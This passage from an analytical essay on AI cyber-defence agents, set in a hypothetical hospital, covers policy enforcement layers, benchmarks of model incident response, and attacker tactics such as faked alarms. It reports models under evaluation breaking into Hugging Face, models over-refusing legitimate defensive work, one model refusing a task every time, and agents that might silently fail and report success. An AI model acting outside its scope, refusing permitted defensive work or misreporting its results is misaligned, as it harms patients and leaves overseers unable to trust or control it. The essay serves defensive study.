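The policy allows the agent to isolate the login server because the label describes only that machine, not the systems that depend on it. A model working from the original sentence might have identified the connection. Translation therefore loses much of plain language's advantage, which is that it can apply to cases nobody listed. In return, the hospital's staff can read the policy, try it on past incidents and get the same answer each time. But a mistranslated rule will also be wrong each time, and if a language model checks the translation, it may misread the original sentence in the same way. Nurses should therefore write some of the test scenarios, since they would know to ask what happens when they cannot log in.

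### Allowing, denying and escalating

IronCurtain enforces its policy in a separate process that every request from the assistant to a tool must pass through. The assistant never handles the user's real passwords and cannot change its own policy or logs. According to Help Net Security, the process first applies fixed rules that protect the constitution, allow actions inside the assistant's sealed-off workspace and reject unknown tools. It then checks each part of the request against the compiled policy and applies the strictest result.

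When the process denies a request, it returns the part of the constitution that explains why. Provos thinks this helps bring a drifting model back to the user's intention. A defender told why it can't isolate the chart server might propose a filter instead.

Users can also let IronCurtain approve some escalated requests without asking them first. An instruction such as "Push my changes to origin" counts as approval for that push, but "go ahead" does not. The feature would rarely help a defender, because nobody at the hospital will have asked it to isolate a particular server in the middle of the night. Most escalations would still need a person who is awake and has time to decide.

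A component that checks only requests also lacks some of the model's information. If the ward has reported that the nurses have printed every chart, isolating the server may be harmless, but the policy will still deny it unless someone has given the policy a way to check this. More seriously, the component cannot supply an action the agent fails to propose. If the agent does nothing while an intruder encrypts the charts, the component has no request to allow or deny. Letting the strictest rule win makes sense for a personal assistant, since the user can usually send a blocked email later, but in a hospital, blocking a defensive action can harm patients.

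A separate component is still better than none. The NCSC published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026 and is preparing formal guidance to replace it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC tells organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, because these can fail in higher-risk settings or an attacker may bypass them. It also recommends sandboxes, network access closed by default, and short-lived credentials that cover only the task. The advice followed several incidents in 2026 in which models under test acted outside their stated scope, though none involved a defensive deployment.

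Limiting the agent's credentials has an advantage over a compiled policy because it does not depend on anyone's interpretation of "patient care". If the agent's account has no permission to change the ward's network segment, the agent cannot change it through that account, however it interprets its instructions. But the provider must then keep someone available who has that permission.

### When a model refuses to defend

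Safety training can also make a model too cautious, since analysing an attack involves much of the same language as carrying one out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an example. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later disclosed that the agents were its own models under evaluation (TechRadar, *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*). Hugging Face's responders wanted a language model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but safeguards on the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own machines, and did in hours what would usually have taken days.

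*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models refuse legitimate requests from defenders. The 2,390 requests came from a competition in which American students defend live systems against professional attackers, so all of them were legitimate. Software searched the models' answers for typical phrases of refusal, and the count included vague advice as well as outright refusals. On this measure, the three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2 per cent of requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 3.3 6.6 per cent.

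The models most often refused some of the most useful work. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests about system hardening (closing weak points before an attacker uses them), 34.3 per cent about analysing malware and 18.9 per cent about responding to incidents. They refused none about analysing logs. Models did refuse this work in the Hugging Face case, probably because the logs were full of working attack code.

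Telling the models that the work was authorised seemed to make them refuse more often. They refused 21.8 per cent of requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6 per cent of the rest. The students may have mentioned it more often when asking for something sensitive, but when Campbell and colleagues removed the mention and kept the task the same, refusals fell to 13.7 per cent. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with attackers who lie about their purpose. The models refused 50 per cent of requests that combined a claim of authorisation with words like "exploit", but the other published rates imply that there were only about ten such requests.

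This matters for written limits because a defender's system prompt will often state that the agent is authorised to act. Campbell and colleagues studied single questions from people, so their results don't show how an agent would respond to such a prompt. They point out that a student can rephrase a refused question, whereas an agent may fail silently and report that it has finished.

Newer models still refuse some defensive work. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models to investigate ten compromised machines. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score but refused every time it was asked to investigate one machine, which a worm had infected through a malicious software package. The other 22 models all produced reports on that machine.

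A refusal affects the ward in the same way as a decision to leave the intruder alone, except that nobody has weighed that choice against the harm to patients. Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, but recommends that defenders vet a capable model they can run themselves before they need one. A small hospital may not have the staff or equipment to do this. In the TechRadar article, a manager at the security company Forescout makes a similar point about smaller defenders and favours giving verified users temporary access to advanced tools. At a minimum, the provider should test its chosen model on real attack logs and ensure that each refusal alerts an engineer or starts a playbook.

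### How language models choose a response

The tests so far suggest that models often find the real threat but disrupt other systems as well. Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, gave four models 40 simulated incidents each. The models could search logs and read emails, and could isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account. The attacker kept advancing for up to 15 steps unless the defender contained it. The results were:

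| Model | Incidents where it acted | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they also acted against the wrong targets. Sonnet 4.5 appears much more careful than GPT-5.2 mainly because it acted less often. It made at least one wrong move in 72 per cent of the incidents where it acted. Across the four models, 38 to 54 per cent of actions followed a check of trustworthy evidence about the target, so a rule requiring such a check would have stopped many of the others.

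These rates may overstate the problem in ordinary incidents. The prompt listed every containment tool with an example of its use, which might have encouraged the models to act, and all the incidents included misleading text planted by the attacker. The scoring did not penalise a model for letting the attacker continue, so the test did not measure any harm that more restraint would have caused. All four models now have successors.

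*SIR-Bench* (2026) reports a better result on a different task, deciding whether an alarm is real. Its 794 cases are based on 129 anonymised incident patterns. The agent it tested dismissed 73.4 per cent of false alarms, within the 70 to 80 per cent observed for human analysts. An agent with that success rate would still accept about 22 of the 84 false alarms in every 100 alarms from the detector described earlier.

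Models can also invent reasons to act. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, count an action as hallucinated if it does not shorten the expected time to recovery. Examples are patching a vulnerability that does not exist and shutting down a machine that has nothing to do with the attack. Their method asks the model for three possible actions and has it predict how many more actions recovery would take after each. It then measures how far the predictions agree:

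λ = exp(−(0.9/3) × Σ(*Tᵢ* − *T̄*)²),

where *Tᵢ* is the prediction for action *i* and *T̄* is the average. If the predictions are all 4, λ is 1. If they are 4, 4 and 5, λ falls to about 0.82. The agent may act only if λ is above 0.9. Otherwise it collects feedback, for example by trying the action on a copy of the network, and asks the model again.

Hammar and colleagues tested this on 25 incidents from public datasets, with five runs each. With the check, 2 per cent of actions were hallucinated, compared with 6 per cent without it. The check requested feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary. It treats inconsistency as a warning, so it would miss a mistake that the model makes every time. Its threshold comes from past examples and may not suit an unfamiliar attack.

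An action can pass this check and still be wrong. Isolating the ward server may well shorten recovery, so it would not count as a hallucination under this definition even if it harmed patients. Hammar and colleagues note that a designer could add a requirement to keep services available. An earlier paper by Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, illustrates how missing information can lead to needless disruption. A model without information about a new vulnerability proposes isolating the machine, but it proposes a specific fix once it can look the vulnerability up. An agent should therefore look for that information before treating isolation as necessary.

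Careful planning also takes time. The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) took 20 minutes on average to plan five actions, which is longer than the attackers in Microsoft's two cases took to reach their victims' data.

Models are also better at finding the damage than at planning how to repair it. In Wang and colleagues' test, the models received a copy of each compromised machine's disk and its security alerts, and wrote reports and a repair plan without changing anything. Three of the 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, graded all the results, including their own, against an expert-written list of 280 items. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.0 per cent for detection and 65.7 per cent for planning, and GPT-5.5 scored 70.7 and 36.0 per cent. The plans often began correctly, by removing a malicious program, but left out later steps such as replacing stolen passwords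 or checking that the service still worked. On the ward, skipping that last check could leave nurses without charts after the intruder had gone.

### The missing test of ethical judgement

No published test appears to measure whether a language model makes sound ethical decisions about isolating systems or redirecting traffic. SecRespond's list includes honesty and the effect on the business, but neither covers what a defender owes to a patient or a neighbouring tenant. Barnes counts actions against the wrong target, so a model that isolated a compromised ward server would be marked correct even if a patient missed a dose as a result. Sleeba C and Nath find that existing tests also fail to capture the safety and legal requirements of police work. Good results on any of these tests are therefore weak evidence that a model will apply the word "disproportionate" as the hospital would.

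A researcher could easily build a basic test by giving a model identical evidence of an intrusion on two servers, one holding medication charts and the other old test data, and recording how often it isolated each over fifty runs. The model should isolate the chart server less often when the evidence is weak. The researcher could then change only how much the tenant pays the provider, which should make no difference. Harder cases, such as a choice between delayed medicine on one ward and stolen psychiatric records on another, would need doctors, patients and tenants to decide the right answer, and they may not agree.

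## How attackers exploit a defender's limits

An attacker who knows or guesses an agent's limits can plan around them. The attacker can provoke a self-inflicted denial of service, an outage caused by the defender's own response. For example, an attacker can cut off access to a ward's charts by making the ward server look compromised, so that the agent isolates it. An intruder can also hide on a system that the rules protect, such as the server that the patient monitors depend on, or work so slowly that the evidence never reaches the threshold for isolation. Attackers can also exhaust the people or budgets that limit action, for example by triggering so many approval requests that the night engineer stops reading them.

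Provocation makes the agent act when it should hold back, while the other three pressures stop it from acting when it should. Sheltering depends on where the intruder is, staying below the threshold depends on how little the intruder does, and exhaustion depends on what happened earlier that night. Operators need to tell these pressures apart because a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, raising the ward server's threshold from 40 to 80 per cent makes isolation harder to provoke, but it also lets a quiet intruder do more before the agent isolates the server.

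### When false alarms cost more than a breach

In the hospital case, a breach of the ward server does 100 units of harm and isolating the server does 40. If an attacker fakes three alarms in a day and the agent isolates the server each time, the isolations do 120 units of harm, more than a breach would, and the attacker never has to break in. A limit of two isolations a day caps the harm from faked alarms at 80 units. But the attacker can use up the limit with two faked alarms and then break in while the agent cannot respond, bringing the total harm to 180 units.

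The outcome depends heavily on what the agent does once it reaches the limit. The table below assumes that the agent cannot tell faked alarms from real ones and that isolation stops an intruder completely. As before, filtering does 5 units of harm and prevents half of an intruder's damage.

| Attacker's plan | Isolate every time | Isolate twice, then do nothing | Isolate twice, then filter | Filter every time |
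|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break in | 40 | 40 | 40 | 55 |
| Fake three alarms | 120 | 80 | 85 | 15 |
| Fake two alarms, then break in | 120 | 180 | 135 | 65 |
| Fake four alarms, then break in | 200 | 180 | 145 | 75 |

If the attacker breaks in without faking an alarm first, filtering does 15 units more harm than isolation. If the attacker fakes one alarm before breaking in, isolation does more harm: 80 units, compared with 60 for filtering. If the agent isolates every time, each further faked alarm adds 40 units, so there is no limit to the harm an attacker can provoke.

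A limit can also be shared too widely. If a provider allows its agent only two isolations a day across all its customers, false alarms at a law firm can use up a hospital's protection. The provider should therefore set a separate limit for each machine. Isolations that an engineer has confirmed as justified should not count towards that limit, because it exists to prevent mistaken ones.

Faked alarms also make real ones less useful. Suppose attackers fake three alarms for every two real intrusions, so that 40 per cent of alarms are real. That is exactly the ward server's threshold, so the alarm no longer helps the agent decide whether to isolate the server. If attackers fake any more, a well-calibrated agent will stop isolating the server on that alarm, which helps real intruders.

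Du and Kiekintveld warn that a naive defender may mistake an administrator's routine scan for an intruder's and isolate the wrong machine. An attacker could cause the same mistake deliberately, so the agent needs evidence that is hard to fake. Anyone who can reach a hospital ward's server can send it odd requests, but only someone who controls the server can make it start copying patient charts to an outside address.

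### Sheltering, waiting and using up the margin

Suppose that, over ten years, the ward server has one real intrusion and one false alarm convincing enough to justify isolation. Isolating the server both times does 80 units of harm in total. Exempting it from isolation does 100, because the intrusion succeeds, so the exemption adds 20 units of harm if it attracts no more intruders. If two more intruders choose the server because the agent will not isolate it, the total rises to 300 units, and much of that harm falls on the patients the exemption is meant to protect.

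The patients did not cause the intrusion, so they are still owed protection. But the hospital should exempt only the monitors' connection from isolation, so that the agent can still partly isolate the server. An intruder who takes refuge there then cannot send data out or reach another tenant, though the charts on the server remain at risk.

An intruder can stay below the threshold for disconnecting the ward if the agent discards earlier evidence. Suppose a first alarm puts the chance of an intrusion at 16 per cent, and the intruder then leaves one faint sign each night that is 1.3 times as likely with an intruder as without one. If the agent starts again from 16 per cent every night, its estimate never exceeds 20 per cent. If it keeps the evidence and the signs are independent, its estimate passes the 40 per cent threshold on the fifth night. The agent must also lower its estimate after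 quiet nights, or a harmless oddity such as a badly configured backup could eventually lead it to disconnect the ward. Filtering makes it much harder for the intruder to avoid a response, because it is worthwhile once the chance of an intrusion exceeds 10 per cent.

Attackers can also use up the safety margin in a rule. In Hsain and Almuhammadi's simulated network, the defender had to keep at least three of five machines running, so each machine the attacker took down left the defender one fewer to isolate. When the attacker could take down only two machines, the shield allowed an average of 72 per cent of the defender's actions. Without that limit, the figure fell to 46 per cent. The share of clean machines fell much less, from 53.9 to 47.5 per cent, partly because taking down an already compromised machine did not reduce the number of clean ones. A provider with a similar rule should therefore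 keep spare machines running, so that it can still isolate others after a few outages.

### A defender designed for misleading evidence

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, address "Shadow-Jitter", their term for tampering with evidence so that a defender overreacts. The attacker controls some of the defender's data sources and can alter, delay or replay their reports within set bounds. The attacker can also add some false records to the history from which the defender learns. At least one data source remains trustworthy, and the attacker cannot change the defender's software.

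The Causal Multi-Agent Decision Framework (C-MADF) is a defence that first learns from past records which events cause which others. Heavy outgoing traffic, for example, should come from a program running on the machine, so a report of heavy traffic without any program activity is suspicious. C-MADF then turns these causal links into a map of the stages of an investigation. The agent may only take actions that follow the map, so it cannot go from a first alert to containment without gathering evidence. If a link is uncertain, C-MADF monitors the case more closely or refers it to a person instead of forbidding the step.

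Two trained policies with the same design but different rewards then assess the permitted actions. The "Blue-Team" policy is rewarded mainly for stopping threats, and the "Red-Team" policy for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. C-MADF also scores from 0 to 1 how clear, complete and certain the case for an action is. If the score is too low or the policies disagree too much, a person decides.

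Zhang and colleagues compared C-MADF with three published intrusion detectors. DUGAT-LSTM and BiLSTM are neural networks that look for patterns over time, and Hybrid Weighted-XGBoost combines many decision trees. All four used the same training and test data from CICIoT2023, a public collection of laboratory traffic from internet-connected devices. Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of C-MADF one at a time. Averaged over three runs, the results were:

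| System | Attacks detected | Harmless records flagged | Flagged records that were attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUGAT-LSTM | 90.5% | 11.2% | 97.9% |
| BiLSTM | 91.5% | 9.7% | 98.2% |
| Hybrid Weighted-XGBoost | 94.1% | 8.4% | 98.5% |
| Full C-MADF | 96.1% | 1.8% | 99.7% |
| C-MADF without the causal model | 95.9% | 59.4% | 90.3% |
| C-MADF without the Red-Team policy | 96.3% | 21.2% | 96.3% |
| C-MADF without the Blue-Team policy | 97.2% | 25.1% | 95.7% |

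The full system found more attacks than the other detectors and flagged far fewer harmless records. The results for the reduced versions are harder to interpret because each flagged more harmless records than any of the three ordinary detectors. Zhang and colleagues say that the Blue-Team policy keeps the system sensitive to attacks, but C-MADF detected slightly more attacks without it.

The 99.7 per cent figure also depends on how common attacks were in the test data. The published rates imply that about 85 per cent of the test records were attacks, but only 10 of the 10,000 machines in the provider's network described earlier were compromised. With the same error rates, C-MADF would flag about 10 compromised machines and 180 healthy ones there, so only about 5 per cent of its alarms would be right, which is far too low to justify isolating a ward server.

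More importantly, the tables contain no results for data altered by Shadow-Jitter. One figure's caption mentions such an attack, but the text describes it as a plot of the ordinary results. The experiments therefore show that C-MADF makes fewer mistakes on this dataset, which is useful, but not how well it resists an attacker who tries to provoke it.

Zhang and colleagues also offer two mathematical guarantees. The first is that an extra check cannot increase the number of mistaken isolations. This is true by definition, because the check can only veto an action. The second concerns tampering:

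false-positive rate after tampering ≤ ordinary false-positive rate + *d*,

where *d* is the largest difference that tampering makes to the probability of any event in the harmless data. If *d* is 0.3, a false-positive rate of 1.8 per cent could rise to 31.8 per cent, so the guarantee is reassuring only when tampering barely changes the data. Neither result limits how many real intrusions the check would let through.

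An attacker might also try to make the two policies disagree, which would trigger a call to a person instead of an outage. Zhang and colleagues propose, but did not test, grouping calls that share a cause and setting a "fatigue budget", a maximum number of calls per analyst in a given period. Urgent cases would still go through at once, while less risky ones would wait. This would protect analysts from a flood of calls, but an intruder who seemed low-risk could keep working while the case waited.

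### Finer responses to traffic floods

*Autonomous Cyber Defense Against Dynamic Multi-strategy Infrastructural DDoS Attacks* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and colleagues, 2023) considers attackers who congest the main links between networks and keep changing their methods. The defender uses reinforcement learning to predict the attacker's next move, and combines filtering, rate limits and rerouting. In tests with real and simulated attack traffic, about 96 to 98 per cent of benign traffic still arrived.

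An attacker who tricks a defence agent into reacting does less damage when the agent's response is more precise. Suppose an attacker makes 10 per cent of a hospital's legitimate traffic look hostile. Disconnecting the hospital would stop all of its traffic, while blocking only the suspicious part would stop 10 per cent. Limiting that part to half its normal rate would stop 5 per cent, and rerouting it over a link with spare capacity would stop none, though it might cause delays. For this reason, Dutta and colleagues describe their fine-grained approach as robust to mistakes by the intrusion detector.

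The result measures traffic, so it does not show who lost the other 2 to 4 per cent. If every user loses a few requests, most will only have to reload a page, but if the losses all fall on one clinic, it may be unable to work. Limiting traffic is also less effective against an intruder already on the ward server, where a few commands may be enough to encrypt the charts.

Duan, Al-Shaer and Garlan (2025), in *Self-Adaptive Dual-Layer DDoS Mitigation using Autoencoder and Reinforcement Learning*, report a system that identified over 98 per cent of malicious traffic flows and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of harmless ones. Even a 1 per cent error rate would affect 1,000 of every 100,000 legitimate connections. *Deterrence of Intelligent DDoS via Multi-Hop Traffic Divergence* (2021) argues that no defence at a single point in the network can perfectly separate an adaptive attacker's unfamiliar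 flood from legitimate traffic. Some errors will therefore remain, and the harm they cause depends on how the agent responds. One option in *Towards Intelligent Defense against Application-Layer DDoS* is to postpone a suspicious request instead of blocking it, so a patient whom the agent wrongly suspects would wait for the appointments page but still reach it.

### Attackers that learn

A defender may do well against a fixed attacker and badly against one that studies it. Du and Kiekintveld used attackers that followed fixed scripts, and they excluded attacks on the defender's learning software. According to Hsain and Almuhammadi, evaluations in the style of the CAGE Challenges also use a fixed range of attackers.

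Hsain and Almuhammadi's attacker instead learned alongside the defender, in ten training runs of 3,000 episodes each. In the version where the attacker could take down any number of machines, more than 75 per cent of machines were clean within the first hundred episodes, while the attacker was still wasting moves on machines it already controlled. As it learned to spread, the defender's results declined for the rest of training, and after about 1,770 episodes they were worse than in the version with a limit on takedowns. A test that stopped after a few hundred episodes would have wrongly suggested that the defender did better without the limit. Both sides could see the whole network, however, so the attacker could not fake an alarm.

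*CyGym* (2025) and *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) search for weaknesses more systematically. Each side begins with a few strategies. The software finds an equilibrium, a mix of strategies for each side such that neither can gain by changing only its own mix. It then trains a new attacker to beat the defender's mix and a new defender to beat the attacker's, adds both to the lists and repeats. If the software could find the best possible opponent each time, the process would end with a defence that no attacker in the game could exploit further. Finding the best opponent is impractical for large networks, so both papers use reinforcement learning to find a good one. A trained attacker may therefore fail to beat the defender only because it did not learn enough.

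Real attackers may not need to train a model on the network they target. *COHORT* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which general language models with no training on a simulated network attacked it at least as well as purpose-trained attackers did. A provider could use such models to test its own defender, and could score each test by how much disruption the model provokes from the defender as well as how many machines it captures.

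An attacker can also interfere with the defender's training. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018) found that this could make a defender choose worse actions, and that including similar attacks in training could reduce the effect. An agent that keeps learning on a live network has the same weakness. If an attacker repeatedly sets off harmless alarms on the ward server, the agent may learn to ignore them.

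### Should the provider publish its rules?

People whose connections an agent may cut have a strong claim to know the rules it follows. A ward that knows its server may go offline can keep paper charts ready. A small law firm can object to a rule that always disconnects the smaller tenant only if it knows the rule exists. Publishing the rules also exposes bad ones. CAGE 4's organisers published the table, so outsiders can criticise CAGE 4 for giving internet users no weight.

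But a provider cannot publish its exact rules without also revealing them to attackers, and some rules are much easier to exploit once they are known. An attacker who knows about the limit of two isolations a day knows that two faked alarms are enough to use it up. Some defences depend on secrecy. *Game Theory for Strategic DDoS Mitigation* suggests creating apparent weaknesses that lure attackers towards places where the defender is ready for them, which would fail if the defender published where those weaknesses were.

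Secrecy is also less reliable than it seems. Du and Kiekintveld's simulated attackers look for decoys by checking whether a service, a password and a newly captured machine seem genuine. An attacker can find an agent's threshold by similar testing. If the threshold has a hundred possible settings and the attacker can see whether the agent reacts to each trial, about seven trials could be enough, since each one halves the remaining range. An attacker may also be able to buy the same commercial product and study it in private.

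The provider can make it harder for attackers to test its threshold by treating such tests as evidence of an attack and by varying the threshold at random. However, two tenants with the same evidence against them may then be treated differently. This is easier to justify for a brief delay than for a long outage.

One compromise is to publish the principles and the ways to appeal but keep the thresholds secret. This may be nearly enough for the ward's manager, who needs to know that the server could go offline, for how long, and whom to phone, but not the exact probability that triggers isolation. Publishing the maximum length of an outage would help an attacker a little, but the ward cannot plan without it.

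A tenant that the agent has already disconnected needs more than published principles. A promise to act "proportionately" could mean a threshold of 10 per cent or 80 per cent, so the tenant cannot tell whether the agent broke its own rules. The provider could even lower the threshold without changing the published principles. An independent auditor should therefore be able to see the thresholds and check individual decisions against them. The provider should also show the tenant the evidence in its own case, except for details that would expose a continuing investigation.

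Attackers can exploit appeals too. An intruder who controls the hospital's email could ask the provider to reconnect the server, and a flood of false appeals could exhaust the staff who review them. The provider should therefore confirm each appeal through a contact agreed in advance, preferably by phone, and review appeals about clinical systems first. It also has to answer quickly, because a patient who needs an injection overnight cannot wait until morning for a decision.

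The compromise works better if the provider also publishes some exact rules. A narrow rule that the agent never disconnects patient monitors still protects patients when attackers know about it, as long as the agent can block the server's other connections. Thresholds and daily limits are more useful to attackers, so the provider should keep them secret until it replaces them, and then publish the old ones. If it changed them every three months, a hospital could check in April whether the agent had followed its rules in February, while an attacker would learn only the old settings. The provider would have to make real changes each time, or an attacker could guess the new settings from the old ones.
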